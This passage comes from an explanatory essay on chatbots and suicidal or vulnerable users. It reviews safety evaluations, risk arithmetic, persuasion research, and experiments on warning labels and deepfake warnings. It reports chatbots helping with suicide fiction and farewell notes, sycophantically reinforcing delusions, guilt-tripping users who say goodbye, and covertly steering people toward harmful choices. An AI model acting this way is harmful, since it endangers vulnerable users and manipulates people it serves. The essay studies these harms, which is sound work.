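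This seems to conflict with the *DelusionEval* result, in which a longer history made discouragement less frequent. The results may differ because Lee's conversation escalated steadily, so the extra messages made the danger more obvious. In a real log, 350 earlier messages may be mostly ordinary talk, or a long run of agreeable replies for the model to imitate. If so, a chatbot may respond well when a user declines dramatically but still miss a slow decline.

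These tests mostly cover general-purpose models, and companion chatbots may well be worse. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers posed as teenagers in health emergencies, including suicidal crises. Companion chatbots responded appropriately much less often than general assistants did.

### Less open encouragement, but continued help with writing

The largest test so far comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that Transluce tested 77 model versions and measured 14 behaviours in each. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own users' chats for patterns and sent Transluce anonymised descriptions.

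Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that leading models are now far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Similarly, the newest large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never facilitated self-harm in *DelusionEval*. However, Jordan News reports that Chinese models did worse overall in Transluce's tests and were less likely to direct users to other people for help.

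Most models were still too willing to help with fiction about suicide, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting distress in such cases and will do the task anyway. During the research, a friend showed her some fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing for them.

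Such requests are hard to judge because many people have good reasons to write about suicide, such as novelists and people who have lost someone. The request may look the same whoever makes it, so the model has to connect it with what the person wrote earlier. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models tested by Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had difficulty when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Mpathic works with AI developers on safety, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but its result matches Transluce's.

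Transluce also found that good and bad conduct increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. Older models were more likely to supply the harmful material without expressing concern, so this is an improvement, though perhaps a small one for someone who ignores the advice and uses the note. Results also depend on what the tester counts, because such a reply would pass a test for including a crisis number but fail one for harmful assistance.

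### From a low rate to a number of people

Even a very low rate of encouragement can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million weekly users, and one in 1,000 of them talked to it about suicide each week, that would be 100,000 people. If it encouraged one in 1,000 of those people to harm themselves, it would encourage 100 people a week, or about 5,000 a year if they were all different people.

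If it led one in 100 of them to harm themselves when they otherwise would not have, that would be about 50 people a year. At one in ten, it would be about 500 a year, and at one in 10,000, one person every two years. Existing research does not establish which of these rates is closest to the true one.

Real test results can't simply replace the invented numbers. V2 Radio's *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* reports that GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails more than 100,000 of those 1.2 million people a week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and a reply can fall short of what the company wants without encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that an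 update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's grading of its own model can show improvement against the company's own standard, but outsiders can't convert either result into a number of people harmed.

Stamatis and colleagues found that the chatbot Ash failed up to 11% of the time on published test questions about suicide and self-harm, but almost never in real conversations. Part of the gap exists because they ran the tests without the banner system. They also counted every direct answer as a failure, even though clinicians considered some of the questions very low-risk.

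To measure the harm itself, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare those who received encouragement with similar users who did not. They would need conversation records from the companies and information about what happened to the users afterwards. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities. Such records would at least show how often encouragement occurs outside tests.

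### When chatbots help

The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the hypothetical chatbot led one in 100 of its suicidal users to seek help, that would be 1,000 people a week, ten times as many as it encouraged to self-harm. This wouldn't excuse the encouragement, because the company could try to prevent the harmful replies while keeping the helpful ones. But any proposal to keep suicidal people away from chatbots altogether should account for the people who would lose that help.

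RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a standard assessment of how well someone can judge replies to a suicidal person. Two of the three came close to mental health professionals, and sometimes surpassed them. However, judging a list of replies is much easier than noticing danger in the middle of a long conversation, and the researchers did not test the models with suicidal people.

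Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot. Their symptoms fell significantly compared with people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any of the chat logs, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and fewer symptoms do not necessarily mean fewer suicide attempts.

In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts are plausible because a suicidal crisis can pass quickly.

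The survey can't show how many of the 30 students would have attempted suicide without Replika, because it had no comparison group and people who liked Replika were probably more likely to take part. The students know what they were thinking at the time, whereas bereaved relatives can only infer what the person who died was thinking. But a survey can only include survivors, so it will always miss anyone who died by suicide because of the chatbot.

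## Why seeing through a message need not stop its effect

The effect of a message depends on the reader as well as the words, so perhaps people who recognise manipulation are safe from it. The argument that they may not be has four premises:

1. A message can produce a feeling whatever the reader believes about its source.
2. Recognising the sender's intent changes the reader's view of the sender, but it need not remove the feeling or refute the content.
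3. To undo an influence, people must notice it, want to undo it, know roughly how large it is, and be able to adjust for it.
4. Someone in an acute suicidal state may lack the motivation or the ability, and the message may repeat what they already believe.

If all four are true, awareness can fail to protect people, and it is most likely to fail for those at greatest risk. It could still help most people most of the time, and there is good experimental evidence that it often does.

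### Feelings that survive disbelief

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later told the story as a warning, but this is one anecdote, and her wish for privacy doesn't prove that she felt strongly.

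Experiments on exclusion are better evidence. In a computer game called Cyberball, the participant's character plays catch with two others. Excluded players receive the ball once or twice at the start and rarely after that (*Mobile Health Interventions*). In *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004), some participants believed they were playing against a computer. Being left out lowered their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence about as much as it did for participants who thought they were playing with real people. In a second experiment, some participants were also told that the other players were following a script, and exclusion still felt similarly bad.

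According to *Facing ostracism*, being left out of a ball-tossing game hurts even when catching the ball costs the participant money.

Being ignored by cartoon figures for a few minutes hurts only mildly, and the pain may pass quickly. Williams later argued that the initial pain of exclusion is automatic but that recovery depends on how people interpret what happened. If he is right, knowing that a computer was responsible might not prevent the pain but could still shorten it. That would be valuable in a suicidal crisis, which may last only an hour or two.

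### What recognition changes

Much of the research on seeing through influence comes from marketing. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the *persuasion knowledge model* in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and of how. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. In Friestad and Wright's model, people combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the persuader. For example, a customer who realises that a shop assistant praises every jacket interprets the praise differently.

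Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on what happens when readers learn that an advertiser has paid for content. Disclosure increased persuasion knowledge and resistance, and it lowered people's opinion of both the source and the brand. Advertisers pay for such content to improve opinion of the brand, so recognizing it as advertising made it less persuasive as well as reducing trust in the source.

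People can think badly of a source and still be hurt by it. In a 2007 study by Gonsalkorale and Williams, exclusion by members of a despised group hurt as much as exclusion by members of the participant's own group. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* repeated the experiment with a more direct measure of hurt and combined the results with the original ones. Contempt for the source did not significantly reduce the hurt, though there may have been a reduction too small to detect.

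The content of a message can also keep affecting someone who has stopped trusting its source. Suppose a rival tells Ben, purely to unsettle him before a presentation, that his last three reports contained mistakes. Ben sees exactly what the rival is doing, but if the reports did contain mistakes, he still has to come to terms with having made them.

A source's motives are evidence about its claims, so recognising them should weaken a message that depends on trust. A companion chatbot's declaration of love loses much of its value if the user concludes that the program would say the same to anyone. Recognising the motives has much less effect when a message leads readers to search their own memories, because they supply the evidence themselves. A lonely person who reads that friends have stopped calling can check the claim without trusting the chatbot.

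### What correction requires

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) used the term *mental contamination* for an unwanted judgement, emotion or behaviour that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or can't control. In *Exclusionary reasons and mental contamination*, Rocchè explains that "unwanted" means the person would prefer not to have been influenced that way.

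Wilson and Brekke argue that correcting for a bias has the four requirements given in the third premise. A teacher marking an essay by a pupil she likes may know that she is biased and want to be fair, but she still has to decide how many marks to take off. She could easily take off too few or too many.

Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of studies that drew people's attention to a possible bias. In some, awareness eliminated the bias. In others, people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For instance, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder, but if they realise why kindness is on their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* reports the same reversal in an experiment with 83 students, half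 of whom were reminded of the earlier task. These findings are not very robust, since many laboratories later repeated a classic study of this kind and found almost no effect to correct.

The Econlib post is by Bryan Caplan, who also doubted that ten words could make him take his own life. He comments that an economist would be inclined to see a mixture of over- and undercorrection as evidence that people are rational. That may be fair to people in general, but one person's overcorrection does not protect another who undercorrects. Overcorrection is also dangerous, because a user who decides that everything a chatbot writes is manipulation may ignore its advice to call a crisis line.

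Some people notice an influence and don't want to undo it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of users who detected a chatbot's sycophancy. Some became more sceptical, but others accepted it or even liked it, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

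Chandra and colleagues also mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Eugene Torres, an accountant, believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their transcripts are better evidence than most because the logs record their suspicions, but they can't show whether the men would have fared even worse without those suspicions.

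Wanting to correct for a message's influence may not be enough either. Rocchè argues that people can sincerely try to disregard something and believe they have succeeded while it still influences them. He also warns that some experiments on bias are not evidence for this. In one that he describes, judges were more likely to impose a high fine on a nightclub called Club 11866 than on one called Club 58, but they probably had no idea that the name was affecting them, so the result can't show that awareness fails. Rocchè suspects that people find it harder to set aside a consideration that looks like a reason than to set aside a random number. If so, a manipulative message built around a real setback would be especially hard to disregard.

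### When awareness works

The best evidence that awareness protects people comes from research on *forewarning*, which means telling people in advance that a message is biased, false or meant to influence them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people who received the same persuasive message. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations overall, so the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned. They reduced it in 16 of the 17 studies.

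The warnings did not fully cancel the messages' effect. In seven studies that included a group given neither warning nor message, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group. This remaining effect is less certain than the warnings' protective effect, because its plausible range included zero when Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between studies.

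Warnings worked best when people cared about the subject. In six experiments that varied this, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered a lot to participants and by almost nothing when it didn't. In a typical study, researchers told students about plans to introduce compulsory final exams, either immediately or years later. Asking people to write down their thoughts between the warning and the message also seemed to strengthen resistance. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist by thinking of arguments for their own view and against the message.

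Another explanation is *reactance*, the urge to resist, often with anger, when one's freedom seems threatened. If reactance were responsible, people should resist most when a warning states outright that someone intends to change their minds, but such warnings worked about as well as those that only described the message's topic and position. Few of the studies measured whether people felt their freedom was under threat, so reactance may still play some part. But a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says is unlikely to provoke it, because agreement doesn't feel like pressure.

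*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that most studies find persuasion knowledge increases people's efforts to cope with persuasion and makes them judge marketers' actions less favourably, but that the results vary considerably.

A warning can fail because people think it applies to somebody else, which Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) called the *illusion of invulnerability*. They taught students to recognise adverts that used sham experts, and the lesson worked much better once the students had seen that such an advert had fooled them personally. A user can therefore know that chatbots flatter people and still assume that praise for their own idea is sincere.

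These studies show that awareness can help. But they measured opinions about matters such as university exams, usually within minutes of a single message, and did not measure whether the message hurt.

### Why a crisis may be different

Wood and Quinn's review contains the closest available evidence for the fourth premise. In three studies, researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no significant effect, presumably because the task kept them from preparing a defence. Wood and Quinn write that an ideal warning would reach people who are thinking about the topic and are motivated and able to consider it carefully.

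The psychologist Edwin Shneidman described suicidal thinking as *constricted*, meaning that the person sees very few options. During a suicidal crisis, pain, exhaustion or alcohol might occupy the mind much as the unrelated laboratory tasks did. This is only an analogy, since those tasks were filler exercises and none of the participants was in crisis.

The message may also support a belief that the person already holds. Wood and Quinn's main estimates come only from messages that opposed people's views, so the participants had a position to defend. Someone who is already convinced that they are a burden has much less to defend when a chatbot agrees. In four studies, warning people that they would receive a more extreme message on their own side had no significant effect on their views before the message arrived, and nobody measured what happened afterward.

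People are also less likely to check a statement that doesn't surprise them. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, even though agreement itself earns it nothing. If users check all answers equally often, the best policy is to push answers away from what users believe. The result is mathematical and not a finding about real companies, but it shows how users who distrust only surprising answers can encourage the sycophancy they would like to avoid.

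Wood and Quinn's results also give a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Warnings worked best when the topic affected people directly, as their own survival does. Most suicidal people are also ambivalent, so they have an opposing view to defend, their wish to live, and a warning might strengthen it.

This is a good objection, and it suggests that the premise is true of suicidal people only at certain moments. Someone might be unable to dismiss a message at midnight that they could easily dismiss at noon.

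### Fifteen messages about a colleague

Awareness can also fail to protect people who are not in distress, if they make a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague dislikes her. She discusses it with a chatbot that tends to agree with her worries, and it sends her 15 messages suggesting that the colleague does dislike her.

The strength of each message as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, L. This is how many times more probable the message would be if the colleague disliked her than if he didn't. Bayes' rule says that after n independent messages

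new odds = old odds × Lⁿ

A trusting user might treat every message as twice as likely if the worry were true as if it were false (L = 2). Dana knows about sycophancy and discounts each message to L = 1.2. Her starting odds are 1 to 9, so after 15 messages they are 1.2¹⁵ to 9, or about 15.4 to 9, which is a probability of 63%.

| Messages | No discount (L = 2) | Dana's discount (L = 1.2) | Full correction (L = 1) |
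|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 10% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 10% |

If the chatbot would have agreed with Dana whether or not the colleague disliked her, its messages are not evidence either way. Fully correcting for this means setting L = 1, so she should stay at 10%. If all 15 messages repeat one real but weak clue, she should count it once and end just below 12%.

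Dana's discount looks sensible for any single message, since none of the 15 shifts her estimate by as much as five percentage points. Her mistake is to treat the messages as 15 independent pieces of evidence when they all come from one chatbot responding to one worry. Knowing that chatbots flatter people won't necessarily help her notice this, and a user who feels appropriately sceptical of every message has little reason to look for it. Dana could also overcorrect. If she treated each message as slight evidence that the colleague likes her, with L = 0.9, she would end at about 2%, whatever he really thinks.

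People don't multiply odds in their heads, so the exact percentages mean little. But the example shows that if the messages keep coming, partly discounting each one can delay a false belief without preventing it.

As the number puzzle showed, users who don't know that a chatbot is choosing examples to fit their guesses can become more certain without learning anything. Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change, because different users become certain of different guesses. Researchers who looked only at the average would therefore conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

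### What a perfectly rational user would do

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who, unlike Dana, make no errors of logic, to test whether such users would be safe from a sycophantic chatbot.

Each simulated user starts out undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, usually the one she finds more likely. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and it reports on one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim, true or invented, would most increase a trusting user's belief in what she just said. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it accurately. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she ever reaches 99% confidence in the false hypothesis. They simulated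 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never spiralled when it was impartial, but spiralled half the time when it was always sycophantic.

Informed users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose its claims, but had to infer from the conversation how often it did so. They spiralled much less often than uninformed users at every level of sycophancy. They still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher rates, the chatbot agreed so regularly that they could detect the sycophancy and stop trusting it. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50–70% for leading models, which is mostly in the range where informed users could detect it.

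A chatbot that never lies could be worse for informed users. When Chandra and colleagues limited the chatbot to true claims, it could still choose facts that suited the user, and it misled informed users more often than the chatbot that invented evidence. They suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. With the truthful chatbot, informed users were at increased risk whenever π was 0.2 or more.

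Something that happens "significantly more often" can still be rare. By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, a user who starts out undecided and understands how the chatbot works will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This understanding therefore protects a perfect reasoner very well. But Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

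They compare their result to *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory in economics. In its standard example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and correctly concludes that each incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts all 60, twice as many people as are guilty. The prosecutor has influenced her decisions without giving her any false beliefs.

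Real users are in a worse position to correct for the bias than these simulated informed users, who never get tired, always want the truth, and lack only knowledge of how large the bias is. The simulations also cover only beliefs, not feelings, so they don't show whether an insult hurts someone who sees through it.

Even for a perfect reasoner, seeing through a chatbot doesn't remove an existing false belief. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, the informed users learned to ignore it and stayed close to the 50% they started from. By the same logic, a user who began 90% sure that nobody liked her would stay near 90% unless she got evidence from somewhere else. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user whose opinion can settle into one of two stable states, one accurate and one delusional. In that model, outside evidence can move the user back to the accurate state if it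 is strong and authentic enough to overcome the chatbot's feedback. How strong it would have to be for a real person is unknown, but Dana could at least ask someone else who works with her colleague.

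## Experiments that warned people about AI influence

To test whether awareness protects people, researchers can tell some participants about an AI influence, leave others uninformed, and compare how much it affects each group. Comparing both with a third group that never sees the message shows whether the warning removed the influence or only reduced it. Since 2022, several teams have run such experiments, telling people that an AI wrote a message, that a video was fake, that a chatbot tends to flatter, or that someone had tailored a message to them. Some of these facts are better reasons than others to discount what one reads or sees, because a forged confession is worthless as evidence but a sound argument is still sound whoever wrote it.

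### Told that an AI wrote the message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model", some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

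Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the people told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it, but support rose about as much in this group as in the group without a label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so at best the label removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Messages labelled as AI raised support by about one point less than those labelled as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was clear only among older participants, at about three points.

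These people were not necessarily being careless. The label "expert AI model" is closer to an endorsement than a warning, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can reasonably accept from a machine. In the group without a label, 31% thought an AI had written the message anyway. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people had firm views on, to make any effect easier to detect. They expect a label would matter more if the message were personal and sounded human, as a companion chatbot's messages do.

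Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether knowing that a message came from an AI weakens its influence, probably because they measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. People can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, so researchers have to measure the change of mind to learn whether the label protected people.

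### Told that the video is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested warnings about deepfakes, AI-made videos of people appearing to say or do things they never did. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated the man's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

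In the first experiment, with 175 people, warned viewers gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second, with 275 people, added viewers who received no warning. They averaged 2.14, while warned viewers averaged 0.62 and the control group −0.29, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. The third, with 223 people, used a different video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of unwarned viewers and 56.0% of warned viewers relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

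Many people who accepted the warning still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said they thought it was fake, but 28 of those 52 gave its content as a reason for thinking the man guilty. The proportion was 44.7% in the second experiment and 50.0% in the third.

Two problems weaken this evidence that awareness can fail. First, viewers who accepted the warning often did so only half-heartedly. When Clark and Lewandowsky asked the warned viewers in the first experiment whether the video was a deepfake, the average answer was close to "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a video may be fake still has some reason to give it a little weight.

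The second problem, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, is that the official existed only in the experiment. Participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that few people who watch a film think a character is innocent just because the film is fiction. That is true, but it also means that participants could have called the official guilty without being fooled.

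The second experiment also tested a vaguer warning that only mentioned that deepfakes exist. It lowered the average guilt rating to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but did not make viewers more likely to think this video was fake. Some of the protection seems to have come from general suspicion. When viewers were wrongly told that a genuine video was a deepfake, the proportion who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

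*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less likely to think the politician was guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

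Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves people without an explanation. If the politician was not driving, they don't know who was, and they may prefer a doubtful explanation to none. Similarly, a lonely user who dismisses a chatbot's account of why friends have stopped calling could be left with no explanation for their silence. The accident was fictional, so the objection about stories applies here too, but the samples were large enough that the warning's partial effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

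### Told that the chatbot flatters

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, came closer to the situation of someone confiding in a chatbot. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Everyone exchanged eight messages with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

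- The basic label stated that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The sycophancy label warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. Participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, as most chatbot users do. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, makes this point in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) and adds that knowing it does not change how our brains respond. That claim may be too strong. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports that a label can weaken an emotional effect.

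The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, made it seem slightly less objective, and left people a little less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no label. The labels also did not reliably change how far participants thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

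The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than the numbers support. The stronger labels reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. These effects are almost the same size, but only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For belief in being right, the data are consistent with improvements of up to 0.19 or 0.20. The experiment therefore shows only that the labels did not help much, and they may have helped slightly.

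It also can't show how much of the flattery's influence the labels removed, because no participants talked to a chatbot that pushed back. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict, so the flattery probably did have some influence.

The forewarnings that Wood and Quinn reviewed worked much better than these labels seem to have. One likely reason is that the persuasive messages in those studies opposed what people already thought, whereas this chatbot took the user's side.

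Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations. The label may affect what people think of the chatbot on reflection, while flattery works by making them feel understood. People may think the warning applies to others, or the label may give them a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. The first explanation fits the unchanged feelings best, but the experiment tested none of them. They also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

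Telling people that a message has been tailored to them also seems to do little to reduce its influence. Carrella and colleagues (2025), cited by Clark and Lewandowsky, found that warnings did not significantly change how persuasive microtargeted political messages were.

### When a chatbot doesn't want the user to leave

Most of these experiments used arguments, false evidence or agreement, but De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied emotional pressure when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play users who chatted briefly with six popular companion apps and then said they were leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, acted hurt, hinted at something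 they had not yet told the user, or role-played holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults talk to a companion-style chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the neutral farewell and 3.60 after the chatbot hinted at something it hadn't yet said. The paper describes the largest increase as up to 14 times, though these two averages imply nearly 16. People stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, 98 seconds after the hint, and between 42 and 63 seconds after the other four manipulative replies.

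The statistical analysis pointed to curiosity as the main reason the hint worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. Some told the chatbot it was being creepy, while many more replied politely, as if to avoid hurting its feelings.

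Noticing the pressure could therefore increase engagement, because a user has to send a message to object. A brief protest before leaving is weak evidence that someone has lost control of the decision. But a company that counts messages could mistake annoyance for success and favor the tactic that caused it.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewell exchanges. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but the hint did not make them more inclined to stop using the app. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. The ratings suggest that they can detect it when a researcher asks, which is easier than noticing it during a conversation.

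HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises a later version of the research, adds that perceiving manipulative intent reduced the engagement that came from curiosity, and calls this "an important cognitive defense". This is the studies' best evidence that people who see through an emotional tactic are less affected by it. But curiosity may be unusually easy to dispel, since users have no reason to stay once they suspect that the chatbot has nothing interesting to tell them. Recognising an attempt to make them feel worthless may not stop people from feeling that way.

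### Covert steering

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations and discuss what to do with a chatbot. The emotional situations involved low self-esteem, conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. For each, participants rated one healthy way of coping and three harmful ones, such as withdrawing from the problem or blaming themselves.

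People shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral chatbot and in 42.3% with a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward one. Giving the steering chatbot a list of established psychological tactics made no real difference (41.5%). In purchasing decisions, the two steering chatbots succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 28% or 36% for the neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

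Nobody warned these participants, and few became suspicious on their own. Signs of a hidden motive came up in the written comments of 8.1% of people who used the steering chatbot and 9.7% of those who used the chatbot with tactics when the situations were emotional. For purchases, the figures were 13.2% and 28.9%. The chatbot with tactics made about twice as many people suspicious about purchases but was about as successful, which suggests that the extra suspicion gave little protection. This conclusion is tentative because each group had only about 40 people and Sabour and colleagues never asked directly whether the chatbot had ulterior motives.

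The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy.

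Participants' beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their environment. People may recognise a guilt trip and resist it, as the later farewell research suggests. But the model may have turned to guilt when the participant was already resisting. The researchers did not randomise the individual cues, so they can't separate these explanations.

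Participants' health choices changed least. When the model had only a covert goal, it strengthened participants' existing preferences less than a set of written cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model dull on health topics, where participants found it more repetitive, and that the cards were unusually persuasive. The result therefore may not mean that people are more careful about their health. The task was also limited to choosing between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

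### When warnings did most

| Study | What people knew | What changed | What did not reliably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An "expert AI model" wrote the message | Who they thought the author was | How far the message moved their views |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | The video was flagged as a deepfake | Ratings of guilt fell by more than half of the video's effect | About half of those who accepted the warning still relied on the video |
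| Spearing and colleagues | The video was flagged as a deepfake | Ratings of guilt fell | Ratings stayed above those of people who had not seen the video |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong | Trust and perceived objectivity fell slightly | Feeling understood, belief in being right, intention to make amends |
| De Freitas and colleagues, with the later version | No warning, but some perceived the intent | Curiosity had less effect on those who perceived it | Manipulative replies still kept people longer on average |
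| Sabour and colleagues | No warning, and few noticed | More suspicion when the chatbot used a list of tactics | How often it steered them to a harmful option |

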